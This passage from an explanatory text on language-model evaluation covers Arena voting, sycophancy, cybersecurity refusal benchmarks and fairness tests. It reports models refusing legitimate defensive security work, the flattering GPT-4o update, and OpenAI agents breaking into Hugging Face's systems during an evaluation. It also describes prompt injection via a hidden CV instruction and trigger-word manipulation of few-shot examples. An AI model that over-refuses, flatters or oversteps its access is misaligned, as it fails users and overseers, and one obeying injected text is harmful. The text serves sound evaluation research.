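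Overlapping margins don't settle the matter, because picking the best of many scores exploits this kind of noise. By a rough calculation, if 27 identical models each had a margin of 20 points, the luckiest would score about 20 points too high. Those extra points matter near the top of the table, although they would raise the expected share of votes against an equal opponent only from 50% to 53%. New votes remove the advantage. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the scores of models it tested privately as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Its April 2026 rules, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allow developers to test several private versions.

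New votes can't correct for a model that its developer has tuned to please voters, because voters do prefer it. Willison (2025) quotes a statement in which LMArena said that Meta's Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena then added the publicly available version to the site. Under the 2026 rules, a developer who launches a model early on Arena must confirm that it is identical to the one the public will get.

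Singh and colleagues also trained a model on data from the site. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts from the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited gains on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard uses an LLM judge and no human votes. This is a fair objection to using the figure to estimate gains on the live site, but the experiment still shows that a model can learn to do well on one kind of test without improving much elsewhere.

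More broadly, LMArena defends itself by arguing that a good benchmark should help developers find the versions people like best. That defence is reasonable as long as the voters want what the eventual users need.

### Models as judges of style

LLM judges share the voters' preference for style. Feuer and colleagues (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found that LLM judges put style above factual accuracy and safety, and that their preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, knowledge or instruction following. A separate study, *Style Over Substance* (2025), found that evaluations favoured answers with factual errors over answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

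LLM judges also favour their own writing. In September 2026 Arena reported that they prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. If people chose a model's answers in 40 of 100 comparisons, the model would choose them in 68. Some of this preference may be justified, since a strong judge often writes the better answer. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* that much of the bias is justified, but that a harmful part remains when the judge's own answer is wrong. Arena's comparison with people suggests that better answers don't fully explain the preference, unless people systematically undervalue them. On questions of style, which have no reference answer, it is difficult to distinguish justified preference from harmful bias.

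The question an evaluator asks the judge makes a large difference. LLM judges agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other on PRBench's true-or-false criteria, which are much more specific than "which answer is better?" *Style Over Substance* proposes rating qualities such as accuracy separately, which significantly improved evaluations by LLM judges, especially on factual accuracy, but not those by crowd workers. An evaluator of naturalness could therefore ask whether the tone suits the reader and whether the length suits the task. The evaluator could also use a judge from a company whose models are not in the comparison.

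### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write responses, scoring the responses with several reward signals and making high-scoring ones more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, among other things, so the new signal may not have been the only cause.

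At the time, OpenAI checked a new model with test sets for mathematics, coding and chat, safety tests, hands-on sessions by its own experts, and a trial release to a small share of users. The test results looked good and the users in the trial seemed to like the model, but some of the experts said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests specifically measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to launch the model based on the users' reactions.

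The trial could hardly have caught the flattery, because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and OpenAI had just trained the model to get good ones. Users also rate an answer right after reading it, when praise for a plan to quit their job is still pleasant and the consequences are months away. Adjusting for length and headings would not have helped either, since flattery can be short and plain.

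Users approved of these answers because they were agreeable, not because they were natural. A competent friend would not have written them. OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for sycophancy and would stop a launch if its experts had doubts, even if the user trial went well. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, it also acknowledged that one default personality cannot suit 500 million weekly users. An average approval rate hides differences between users, because a model can please most people while seriously harming a few who are in distress.

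### Preference beside correctness

Votes do reflect correctness to some extent. The correlation that Ren and colleagues found implies that Chatbot Arena scores and general capability would rank about 71% of model pairs the same way. More recent evidence suggests that votes agree less with factual accuracy.

In July 2026, Arena began fact-checking a sample of the answers people had voted on. A program extracts the claims that a web search could settle, AI search agents estimate how likely each claim is to be true, and the answer with the higher average likelihood wins the comparison on facts. Across more than two million claims, Arena found a weak positive correlation between a model's preference score and its factual accuracy, and describes the two as "largely orthogonal".

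In ordinary text conversations, 87% of the claims were true, and answers contained five claims on average. If errors were independent, an answer with five claims would contain at least one error about half the time. Errors probably cluster in difficult answers, which would make the real share lower. Even so, a voter who checks nothing will approve of many answers that are partly false. Long answers with many facts make this worse, because they can look thorough and win the vote while containing more claims that could be wrong.

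Most of the models that people liked best fell in the ranking as Arena gave more weight to facts. Some of this is expected, because models at the top of one ranking usually place lower on any other that is only loosely related to it. But OpenAI's and xAI's models mostly rose or stayed level, while Anthropic's and Google's stayed level or fell.

Measuring only factual accuracy is as incomplete as measuring only preference, since a model can avoid false claims by saying nothing informative. Preference scores can reveal that an accurate model writes letters nobody wants to send, but evaluators still need a correctness test to check whether a pleasant letter cites the right lease.

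Once the tenants' advice office has a shortlist of models that get housing law right, it could collect its own votes by having advisers and some clients compare unlabelled letters. Ideally, the readers would include a former landlord or two. If readers would prefer one model's letters 64% of the time in the long run, a hundred comparisons will usually be enough to show that it is ahead. Detecting a lead of 10 rating points would take nearly 5,000 comparisons, but the office can safely ignore a difference that small.

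## Refusal of risky requests and the CyberSecEval tests

A tenant whose landlord has changed the locks might ask a chatbot how to get back into her flat, and a burglar could ask the same question. If the model refuses, the tenant loses help she needs, but if it answers in detail, it may help the burglar rob someone. Correctness scores measure neither problem because the benchmarks consist almost entirely of harmless questions. A model that answered every question correctly would also explain how to commit fraud, and training it to refuse would not raise its score.

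### Two errors and one score

Evaluators test refusal with two sets of requests, one risky and one harmless. The compliance rate is the share of risky requests that a model carries out. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses because it mistakes them for risky ones. Either rate means little alone, since a model that refuses everything has a compliance rate of zero and a model that answers everything has a false refusal rate of zero.

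Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, combine the two in a measure called refusal quality:

$$\text{refusal quality} = \text{correct compliance rate} + \text{correct refusal rate} - 1$$

The correct compliance rate is the share of harmless requests that the model carries out, and the correct refusal rate is the share of risky requests that it refuses. Here are four invented models:

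| Model | Risky requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Harmless requests carried out | Refusal quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95% | 70% | 30% | 0.25 |
| Balanced | 85% | 10% | 90% | 0.75 |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Answers everything | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |

The strict model ranks higher on risky requests alone but lower on refusal quality, because it refuses 70% of harmless requests. Medical statisticians use the same formula, called Youden's J, to judge diagnostic tests. *RefusalBench* (2026) applies it to requests about biology and gives its range as −1 to +1. A negative score means that a model refuses harmless requests more often than risky ones.

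Plain accuracy over a mixed set of requests is a worse summary because it depends on the proportion of each kind in the set. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tests whether AI agents correctly choose between going ahead with an action and holding back. An agent that always went ahead would have an accuracy of 52.8% but a refusal quality of zero. The models tested wrongly held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have gone ahead, and wrongly went ahead in 1.0% of the others.

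### When risky requests are rare

Refusal quality weights the two rates equally, but a chatbot doesn't get equal numbers of risky and harmless requests. For example, it might receive 10,000 requests in a week, of which 100 are risky.

| | Strict model | Balanced model |
|---|---|---|
| Risky requests refused | 95 | 85 |
| Risky requests carried out | 5 | 15 |
| Harmless requests refused | 6,930 | 990 |
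| Harmless requests carried out | 2,970 | 8,910 |
| Share of refusals that are mistaken | 98.6% | 92.1% |

Even the balanced model's refusals are mostly mistaken, because harmless requests outnumber risky ones 99 to 1. If its false refusal rate fell to 1%, it would still refuse 99 harmless requests and 85 risky ones out of every 10,000 requests.

Mistaken refusals can be the most common error without doing most of the harm. The strict model carries out ten fewer risky requests than the balanced one but mistakenly refuses 5,940 more harmless ones, or 594 for each additional risky request it stops. It is the better choice only if carrying out one risky request does more harm than 594 mistaken refusals. That may be true of a request for help with shutting down a hospital's computers, but hardly of a request for a rude limerick. The formula for refusal quality also weighs the two errors against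 each other. With this mix of requests, one percentage point is one risky request or 99 harmless ones, so the formula gives one risky answer the same weight as 99 mistaken refusals.

The example also applies a single false refusal rate to all harmless requests. Benchmarks usually measure that rate on borderline requests, which look risky but aren't, and hardly any model refuses a plainly harmless request, such as one for a soup recipe. A published false refusal rate of 10% therefore doesn't mean that the model refuses one in ten ordinary requests.

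### Benchmarks of harmless requests

XSTest and OR-Bench are two well-known collections of borderline requests. A typical example is a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, which is a harmless task despite the alarming verb. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on such collections in August 2026. The models refused hardly any of the requests in the classic collections, so a good result on one of these is now weak evidence about a current model.

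The remaining refusals were partly due to chance. Jordan repeated the requests that each model had refused, except the openly harmful ones. Depending on the model, between 9 and 144 of these requests were refused on some of the new tries and answered on others. A refusal rate based on one try per request is therefore less precise than it appears.

An average refusal rate can also hide differences between groups of users. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined requests from people who defend computer systems. Models refused requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as neutrally worded ones. They refused 43.8% of requests for help with hardening a system (closing its weak points before an attack). They refused more often when defenders explained that they had permission, possibly because the models treated the explanation as a trick.

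Saebo and colleagues recount that in July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's internal agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked leading models for help with its defence, but they refused critical parts of the work, and the company switched to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

### How current models do on CyberDualEval

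Saebo and colleagues built their benchmark from 430 tasks based on software flaws, some from real products and some from security competitions. For each task, they separately ask for an explanation of the flaw, a proof of concept (a small demonstration that the flaw is real), and an exploit, which uses the flaw to do something harmful, such as taking control of a machine. The first request also requires finding the flaw.

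Explanations count as safe and exploits as risky. Proofs of concept can be either, so three security experts rated each one from 1 to 4 by how far it would take an attacker towards a working exploit. In the main results, levels 1 and 2 count as safe and levels 3 and 4 as risky, which gives 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

To check the scale, the researchers had two models write exploits with and without a finished proof of concept. At level 4, the proof of concept raised one model's successes from 15 to 26 out of 27. The expert ratings are less reliable, since two experts agreed on which side of the line a request fell only 82.4% of the time.

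| Model or policy | Safe requests accepted | Risky requests refused | Refusal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain flaws, refuse everything else | 73.3% | 100% | 0.733 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.4% | 100% | 0.724 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.5% | 100% | 0.555 |
| Opus 5.5 | 37.6% | 100% | 0.376 |
| GLM 5.3 (open-weight) | 100% | 0% | 0 |

Five of the seven closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, refused every risky request. They also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones, including every proof of concept at levels 1 and 2. The best of them, GPT-6 Astra, scored slightly below a crude policy of explaining flaws and refusing everything else. The three open-weight models refused almost nothing and completed 59% to 64% of the risky tasks that the researchers could check.

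Whether the closed models are too cautious depends on which requests count as risky. GPT-6 Astra refused only five of the 430 requests for an explanation. If an evaluator counted every proof of concept as risky, the model's refusal quality would rise from 0.72 to 0.99 with no change in its behaviour. Saebo and colleagues report results for several definitions of a risky request.

It is harder to defend refusing less dangerous requests more often than more dangerous ones. Opus 4.8 refused 93.0% of the less dangerous proofs of concept and 75.8% of the more dangerous ones, so its refusal quality on proofs of concept alone would be −0.17. Over the whole benchmark it scored 0.554, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, but Opus 4.8 accepted more requests of both kinds, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused every risky request. A bank and a security researcher would probably not choose the same model, so reports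 of refusal quality should also include the two refusal rates.

Providers' content filters or automatic switches to another model accounted for 99.5% of the closed models' refusals. The scores therefore reflect the service more than the model, and a provider could change them quickly by adjusting the filter. In 12 cases, Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra had left a working proof of concept or exploit in its files before the refusal, so counting refusals slightly overstates how much help the services withheld.

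A user's stated reason for a request can make a model refuse more often or less often, but it did not help either service distinguish safe requests from risky ones. In a subset of 50 tasks, each request included an added sentence saying, for example, that the user worked in a security team or was doing a lab assignment. Opus 5.5's acceptance of safe requests fell from 53.4% to between 37.0% and 50.7%, depending on the sentence. GPT-5.6 Terra's correct refusals fell from 54.5% to as little as 20.8%.

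### CyberSecEval 1 and code that works but is insecure

CyberSecEval is a suite of cybersecurity tests that Meta has published in four versions since 2023. It measures whether models refuse risky requests. It also measures whether they answer harmless requests with working but insecure code, a danger that refusal can't address.

Suppose the tenants' advice office asks a model for a web page where advisers type a client's surname to see her file. The model's code inserts whatever they type directly into a database command. The page finds every client in the office's tests, so a correctness benchmark would pass it. The office still shouldn't use it, because a stranger could type part of a database command instead of a surname and read everyone's files.

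Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023), in *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL*, test for such code with static analysis, which means searching the text of a program for suspicious patterns without running it. Their Insecure Code Detector has 189 rules covering 50 types of insecure practice in eight programming languages. The test has four steps:

1. The detector searches a large collection of open-source code for insecure lines.
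2. The evaluators turn each find into a prompt. Some prompts contain the ten lines before the insecure one and ask the model to continue, while others describe in words what the code should do.
3. The model writes its code.
4. The detector searches that code for insecure practices.

On average, the detector flagged 30% of the outputs from the seven models of 2023. To check the detector, the researchers labelled 50 outputs per language by hand. They found that 96% of the code it flagged was insecure (its precision) and that it flagged 79% of the insecure code (its recall). These figures suggest that about 36% of the models' outputs were insecure, since the correctly flagged outputs make up 28.8% of the total (96% of 30%) and represent 79% of the insecure ones. The prompts come from places where a human programmer had written something insecure, so neither the 30% nor the 36% applies to programming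 in general.

Models that were better at coding tended to write more insecure code. Bhatt and colleagues speculate that these models had learned insecure practices more thoroughly from their training data. The researchers measured coding quality by comparing each model's text with the original code, which contained the insecure practice. A model that copied the original closely would therefore score well on quality and badly on security, which may explain part of the pattern.

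The first version also sent the models 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks, and an LLM judge decided whether each response would be useful to an attacker. The models complied with about half of the requests. This measure depends on skill as well as willingness, so a weak model that tries to help but produces nonsense counts as non-compliant and can look safe.

### CyberSecEval 2 and the false refusal rate

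A model may comply with few risky requests because it judges them well or because it refuses any request that mentions computers. To distinguish these cases, *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) added a set of borderline but harmless requests and proposed the false refusal rate to measure how often models refuse them.

On average, models complied with 52% of requests for help with cyberattacks in the first version of CyberSecEval and 28% in the second. Bhatt and colleagues believe developers had trained their models to refuse more often, and they are probably right. But the two averages cover different models, with Llama 3 and Gemini Pro among the newer ones, so the drop doesn't show how much any single model improved.

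Several models kept their false refusal rates below 15%, but CodeLlama-70B, a Meta model for programming, refused 70% of legitimate security questions. It was also much better than earlier CodeLlama models at refusing to help with attacks, and close to the leading models of the time, so its compliance rate alone would have made it look like a clear success.

The second version also tests for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will read. A job applicant might, for example, add a line to her CV telling any AI that reads it to recommend her. A model that follows such instructions may do every ordinary task correctly and still be unsafe to connect to an inbox. No model reliably resisted these injections. The paper's abstract reports that they worked 26 to 41% of the time, but its results section gives 17.1% as the lowest rate.

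A third new test covered chatbots that can run the code they write. Models complied with 13 to 47% of requests to misuse that ability, for example by attacking the computer the code runs on. A judge model read the code, but nobody ran it, so some of the compliant answers might not have worked.

### CyberSecEval 3 and its eight risks

*CyberSecEval 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) extended the suite to eight risks and stated the limits of each test. The first four rows of the table cover harm to outsiders, and the other four cover harm to the people who build or use an application.

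| Risk | Test | Limit stated by Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiving people into giving up access | The model writes to a simulated victim | Simulated victims may not behave like people |
| Assisting human attackers | Volunteers attempt hacking exercises with the model's help | Only large effects would be detectable |
| Attacking without human help | The model works through an attack on a test machine | No advanced agent tools |
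| Finding and exploiting flaws | Small artificial programs | Real software is far larger |
| Obeying injected instructions | A set of prompts with injections | Single prompts only |
| Writing insecure code | Prompts and detector from version 1 | Only obviously insecure practices |
| Running harmful code | Requests to misuse a code interpreter | Single prompts, no jailbreaks |
| Helping with cyberattacks | Requests for help, as in version 1 | Single prompts, no jailbreaks |

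The restriction to single prompts matters because a determined attacker will rephrase a request until it works. If a model refuses 95% of risky requests and each new wording is an independent attempt, someone who tries 20 wordings has a 64% chance of getting an answer. Real attempts are not independent, but the refusal rate for single prompts is still likely to overstate the protection. A user whose harmless question is refused has less reason to keep rephrasing it.

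The test with volunteers is the part of the suite most like a user study. Wan and colleagues recruited 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in attacking systems, and gave each an hour with a search engine, then an hour with both the search engine and Llama 3 405B. The volunteers showed no statistically significant improvement with the model, even though practice from the first hour should, if anything, have helped them in the second. However, the study was too small to detect a modest effect.

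Llama 3 405B wrote insecure code in 31% of the completion tests and 39% of the tests with written instructions, about the same as GPT-4 Turbo. Meta recommends filtering such code with Code Shield, which uses the same Insecure Code Detector that scores the test. A model behind this filter is bound to score better on the benchmark, because the filter removes the patterns that the test counts. Insecure code that the detector misses passes both the filter and the test.

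Wan and colleagues also tested a filter for risky requests. When Llama Guard 3, a separate model that checks text for harmful content, screened both prompts and answers, it roughly halved Llama 3 405B's compliance with requests for help in attacks, but it wrongly blocked 10% of the borderline harmless requests. When it screened only the answers, it wrongly blocked 2%. A developer can therefore choose between more protection and fewer mistaken refusals, but a correctness score doesn't measure either.

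### CyberSecEval 4 and the return to correctness

The two main additions to the fourth version, both from 2025, measure how well models help defenders. One, AutoPatchBench, tests whether a model can repair a flaw that makes a program crash. Meta (2025) collected 136 such flaws from real software. Testers had found them by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge amounts of semi-random input until it fails.

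A repair can stop a crash and still be wrong, for example if it fixes a program that crashes on certain picture files by making it ignore all pictures. AutoPatchBench therefore checks each repair in stages. It first confirms that the program builds and no longer crashes on the original input, then fuzzes it for ten more minutes, and finally compares its internal behaviour with that of a version repaired by a human developer.

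In a trial on 113 of the simpler flaws, models produced repairs that passed the first stage about 60% of the time, but only 5 to 11% passed every stage. Even that range was too high. Of 44 repairs by Llama 4 Maverick that had survived the fuzzing, the automatic comparison approved 12 and security experts approved 5. Perhaps one repair in twenty was fit to use, but a simple correctness test would have put the success rate at around 60%.

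The other addition, *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), tests models on the work of security analysts. Each multiple-choice question is about either a log of what a piece of malware did or a report on a group of attackers. Several options can be right, and a model gets the point only if it chooses all of the right ones and no others. Models correctly answered 15 to 28% of the questions on malware and 43 to 53% of those on reports.

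Both additions are correctness benchmarks, though AutoPatchBench is an unusually thorough one. CyberSecEval began by measuring what correctness benchmarks leave out, but it has grown partly by adding more correctness tests. The suite is large, but Meta's list of the tests in version 4 includes none for fairness, naturalness or speed, so a model could do well on all of them and still be slow, stilted and biased. DecodingTrust, a suite for trustworthiness, tests some of these qualities.

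### The newest scores

The latest results for the suite come from Inspect Evals' *CyberSecEval 4*, part of a public library of evaluation code. In April 2026 its maintainers ran eight of the tests on GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. To save money, they used only a small part of each test.

| Test | Items used | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code from written instructions | 45 of 1,916 | 33–49% insecure |
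| Insecure code in completions | 45 of 1,916 | 33–44% insecure |
| Requests for help with attacks | 23 of 1,000 | 1 to 8 harmful answers |
| Borderline harmless requests | 17 of 750 | 0 or 1 refused |
| Questions on malicious software | 14 of 609 | 21–29% correct |
| Questions on threat reports | 13 of 588 | 46–69% correct |

These samples are too small to rank the models. A model that refuses none of 17 harmless requests could still have a false refusal rate as high as 16%. The figures for insecure code are a little more informative because every model did badly. The detector flagged at least a third of each model's code, compared with 30% on average in 2023, although models had become far better at programming since then. This seems to conflict with the aiXamine results, in which models that hallucinated less also wrote more secure code. But the two suites use different tests, and CyberSecEval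 draws all its prompts from code that its detector had already flagged.

Reports of harmful answers should also include the number of refusals. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gave harmful answers to 8 of the 23 requests for help with attacks. Claude refused 10 of the other 15, while GPT-5.4 answered all 15 in ways that the judge considered harmless. Users would notice this difference even though the two models had the same compliance rate.

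### How far to trust the detector and the scoring

The detector's recall of 79% probably holds only for tests like Meta's own. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) compared static analysers' warnings with stricter evidence, such as whether an attack on the program succeeded. On one set of tasks, the analysers found 80 to 94% of the insecure programs, but the set's makers had chosen those tasks because analysers flag their solutions. On other tasks, the analysers missed more than 94% of the insecure programs that otherwise worked, and a program they flagged was barely more likely to be insecure than one picked at random.

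CyberSecEval chooses its tasks in much the same way, by collecting code that its detector flags. If that detector also misses most other kinds of insecurity, a model could pass the test by making mistakes that no rule covers. Researchers still rely on the detector. *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025), for example, counted any program that matched none of the detector's rules as secure. A low share of flagged code is therefore poor evidence of safety, although a high share is good evidence of a problem, since the flags were mostly right when people checked them.

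Scores can also depend on details of the evaluation program unrelated to the model. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models and found 15 recurring faults. One benchmark's program cut off each answer at the first line break. Qwen3.6 reached a line break while still reasoning, so the program recorded an empty answer. Letting the model finish raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. When the researchers applied consistent settings to all the benchmarks, nine of the ten models moved by at least three places in at least one ranking.

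The audit did not include CyberSecEval, but Inspect Evals found a similar fault in its version of the suite. If a judge model wrapped its verdict in extra formatting, the program couldn't read it and silently recorded a zero or a fail. The fault affected three tests, including the one with simulated victims. The maintainers corrected it ten days after producing their published results.

False refusals are also easy to miscount. Inspect Evals detects them by searching for typical refusal phrases, so a response that changes the subject without using one may be counted as help. CyberDualEval avoids much of this uncertainty by telling models to print a fixed code word when they refuse and by recording the provider's filter messages.

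### From test scores to real attacks

Even a perfectly scored test would not show how much harm a model causes. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that a risk assessment must establish what could go wrong, how often it will happen and how bad the consequences would be. A benchmark covers only what could go wrong and part of how often it will happen. Whether criminals adopt a model also depends on whether it saves them money, lets them attack more people, requires little expertise and helps them avoid detection.

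Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is fraudulent email. Language models write it fluently, yet reports of such fraud to the FBI's complaint centre did not rise notably in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT appeared, so the writing may never have been what limited it. They also mention an older theory that some swindlers write implausible messages on purpose so that only the most gullible people reply, in which case a test that rewards persuasive writing measures the wrong skill.

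The argument about method still holds, but its evidence is now dated. Saebo and colleagues cite a 2026 report by Anthropic that engineers with no security background obtained working exploits overnight from Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company released only to selected organisations. That removes one obstacle to adoption, the need for expertise, at least for people with access to such a model. The intrusion at Hugging Face also shows that models can now do damage outside a laboratory, though no criminal was involved. Neither case shows how many attackers use these models or what they gain from them, the information that Lukošiūtė and Swanda find missing.

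Defenders have a similar complaint about tests of helpful work. *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)*, by SentinelLABS, a security company's research arm, reviews four benchmarks, including CyberSecEval 3 and CyberSOCEval. It objects that they pose isolated questions with the evidence already selected, whereas analysts spend much of their time deciding what to look at. None of the four measures how quickly a team detects or contains an attack. SentinelLABS considers CyberSecEval 3 useful for policy but a weak basis for deciding whether to give a model to a security team. That decision would require a trial with the team, for the same reason that Bean and colleagues wanted trials with patients.

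## Fairness, privacy and the DecodingTrust tests

The tenants' advice office might get more requests for a free lawyer than it can handle and ask a model to decide which applicants qualify under the office's written rules. The model could be right equally often about men and women and still treat the women worse, so the office wouldn't discover the problem even by scoring correctness separately for each group.

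### Equal accuracy with unequal treatment

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group qualify. The model accepts all 50 qualified men and 10 unqualified men. It accepts 40 of the 50 qualified women and no unqualified women.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants accepted | 50 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Unqualified applicants accepted | 10 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Accepted in total | 60% | 40% |
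| Correct decisions | 90% | 90% |

The model makes ten mistakes about men and ten about women, so its accuracy is 90% for both. But its mistakes give men a lawyer they aren't entitled to and deny women one they are entitled to.

Measures of group fairness compare how a model treats different groups on average. The demographic parity difference (DPD) is the gap between the groups' acceptance rates:

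$$\text{DPD} = \left|\,P(\text{accepted} \mid \text{group 1}) - P(\text{accepted} \mid \text{group 2})\,\right|$$

In the example it is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and a value of zero would mean that both groups had the same chance of getting a lawyer. This measure ignores who qualifies. The equalised odds difference (EOD) takes that into account by comparing two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of qualified people whom the model accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unqualified people whom it accepts. The EOD is the larger of the two gaps between the groups:

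$$\text{EOD} = \max\left(\,|\text{TPR}_1 - \text{TPR}_2|,\; |\text{FPR}_1 - \text{FPR}_2|\,\right)$$

Here the true positive rates are 1 for men and 0.8 for women, and the false positive rates are 0.2 and 0. Both gaps are 0.2, so the EOD is also 0.2.

### Why the two measures can conflict

The measures agree in this example because the same number of men and women qualify. If 60 of the men and 40 of the women qualified, a model that made no mistakes would accept 60% of the men and 40% of the women. Its EOD would be zero, but its DPD would be 0.2. To accept 50 people from each group, it would have to turn away 10 qualified men and accept 10 unqualified women. The DPD would then be zero, but the EOD would rise to 10/60, or about 0.17.

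This happens with any two groups that qualify at different rates. If a share *b* of a group qualifies, the model's acceptance rate for that group is *b* × TPR + (1 − *b*) × FPR. When both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, the gap between their acceptance rates is

$$\text{DPD} = |b_1 - b_2| \times |\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}|$$

The gap disappears only if *b* is the same for both groups or if TPR equals FPR. In the second case, qualified people are no more likely than unqualified ones to get a positive prediction, so the model is useless for the task.

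The office's choice of measure should depend partly on how far it trusts its own rules. If applicants must be named on the lease, and many couples put only the man's name on it, fewer women will qualify for a reason unrelated to need. A model could apply that rule with an EOD of zero and still disadvantage women. The DPD would reveal the gap, but the office could close it by accepting more women at random, which would do little for those who most need a lawyer.

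The conflict also appears in practice. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) compares ways of making predictions fairer, partly on Adult, a set of US census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. One conventional machine-learning method cut the gap between positive predictions for men and women from 0.181 to 0.048, but a fairness measure based on errors worsened from 0.096 to 0.218. Another method improved both measures. Accuracy stayed between 84% and 85% throughout, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the difference.

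### What DecodingTrust tests

*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known suite that covers both fairness and privacy. It tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from eight perspectives, grouped under the name trustworthiness. For most of these perspectives, it compared how the models behaved under ordinary conditions and when something in the prompt misled them.

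| Perspective | Ordinary condition | Misleading or harder condition |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Continuing the opening of a text | Instructions that encourage offensive language |
| Stereotype bias | Agreeing or disagreeing with stereotyped statements | Instructions to be biased against a particular group |
| Adversarial robustness | An existing set of deceptively altered texts | New alterations designed to fool other models |
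| Out-of-distribution robustness | Texts in a normal style | Unusual styles, such as Shakespeare's, and events after the models' training |
| Robustness to adversarial demonstrations | Sound examples in the prompt | Examples with false patterns or hidden triggers |
| Privacy | Instructions to protect personal details | Examples of an assistant revealing them |
| Machine ethics | Judging whether everyday actions are wrong | Instructions or excuses that play down the wrong |
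| Fairness | Predicting income from balanced records | Unbalanced records or examples |

The toxicity results show the largest change. Wang and colleagues gave each model about 1,200 harmless openings and had it continue each one 25 times. Perspective API, an automated service, rated how offensive each continuation was on a scale from 0 to 1. With ordinary instructions, 0.3% of the openings led GPT-4 to produce at least one continuation that scored 0.5 or more, compared with 1.2% for GPT-3.5. With instructions that lifted the usual restrictions and encouraged rudeness, the figures rose to 100% and 99%.

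A figure of 100% means that every opening produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries, not that every continuation was toxic. If each continuation independently had a 17% chance of being toxic, about 99% of the openings would produce at least one. The measure describes the worst that a persistent user is likely to see.

GPT-4 usually did better than GPT-3.5 under ordinary conditions, but it was often easier to mislead. On a set of everyday moral questions, GPT-4 labeled 4% of wrong actions "not wrong", and GPT-3.5 labeled 6% that way. When the prompt told the models to prefer that label for wrong actions, GPT-4 used it for 100% of them and GPT-3.5 for only 8.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 follows instructions more precisely, including harmful ones. If they are right, this skill can make a model more useful to dishonest users as well as honest ones.

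Accuracy can also stay high while someone manipulates a model. In one test, the prompt contained 16 negative texts as examples, half of which had a meaningless word inserted and the false label "positive". GPT-4 then labeled 89% of test texts containing that word as positive, but still classified 95% of ordinary texts correctly. An evaluator who checked only ordinary texts would have missed the manipulation. GPT-4 had arguably learned what the examples taught, so the danger depends on who can put examples into the prompt.

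### Accuracy and fairness on the income task

To test fairness, Wang and colleagues turned records from Adult into sentences and asked the models whether each person earned more than $50,000. Each test set contained 200 people. When high incomes were equally common among men and women, the DPD was 0.21 for GPT-4 and 0.17 for GPT-3.5, a difference too small to mean much with so few people. On unbalanced data, GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 (85.5% against 73.0%), but its DPD was much larger (0.71 against 0.46). Wang and colleagues interpret these results as a trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

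Much of that trade-off is arithmetic. In their most unbalanced test set, every man has a high income and no woman does. A model is therefore right whenever it predicts a high income for a man or a low one for a woman. With equal numbers of men and women,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{P(\text{high} \mid \text{man}) + 1 - P(\text{high} \mid \text{woman})}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{DPD}}{2}$$

as long as the model predicts high incomes more often for men. Both models fit this formula exactly, since 0.5 + 0.71/2 is 0.855 and 0.5 + 0.46/2 is 0.73. (The paper attributes GPT-3.5's figures to this test set in one table and to a milder one in another, but the exact fit points to this one.) A model that made no mistakes here would have the largest possible DPD, 1. The larger gap therefore isn't evidence that GPT-4 was more biased than GPT-3.5.

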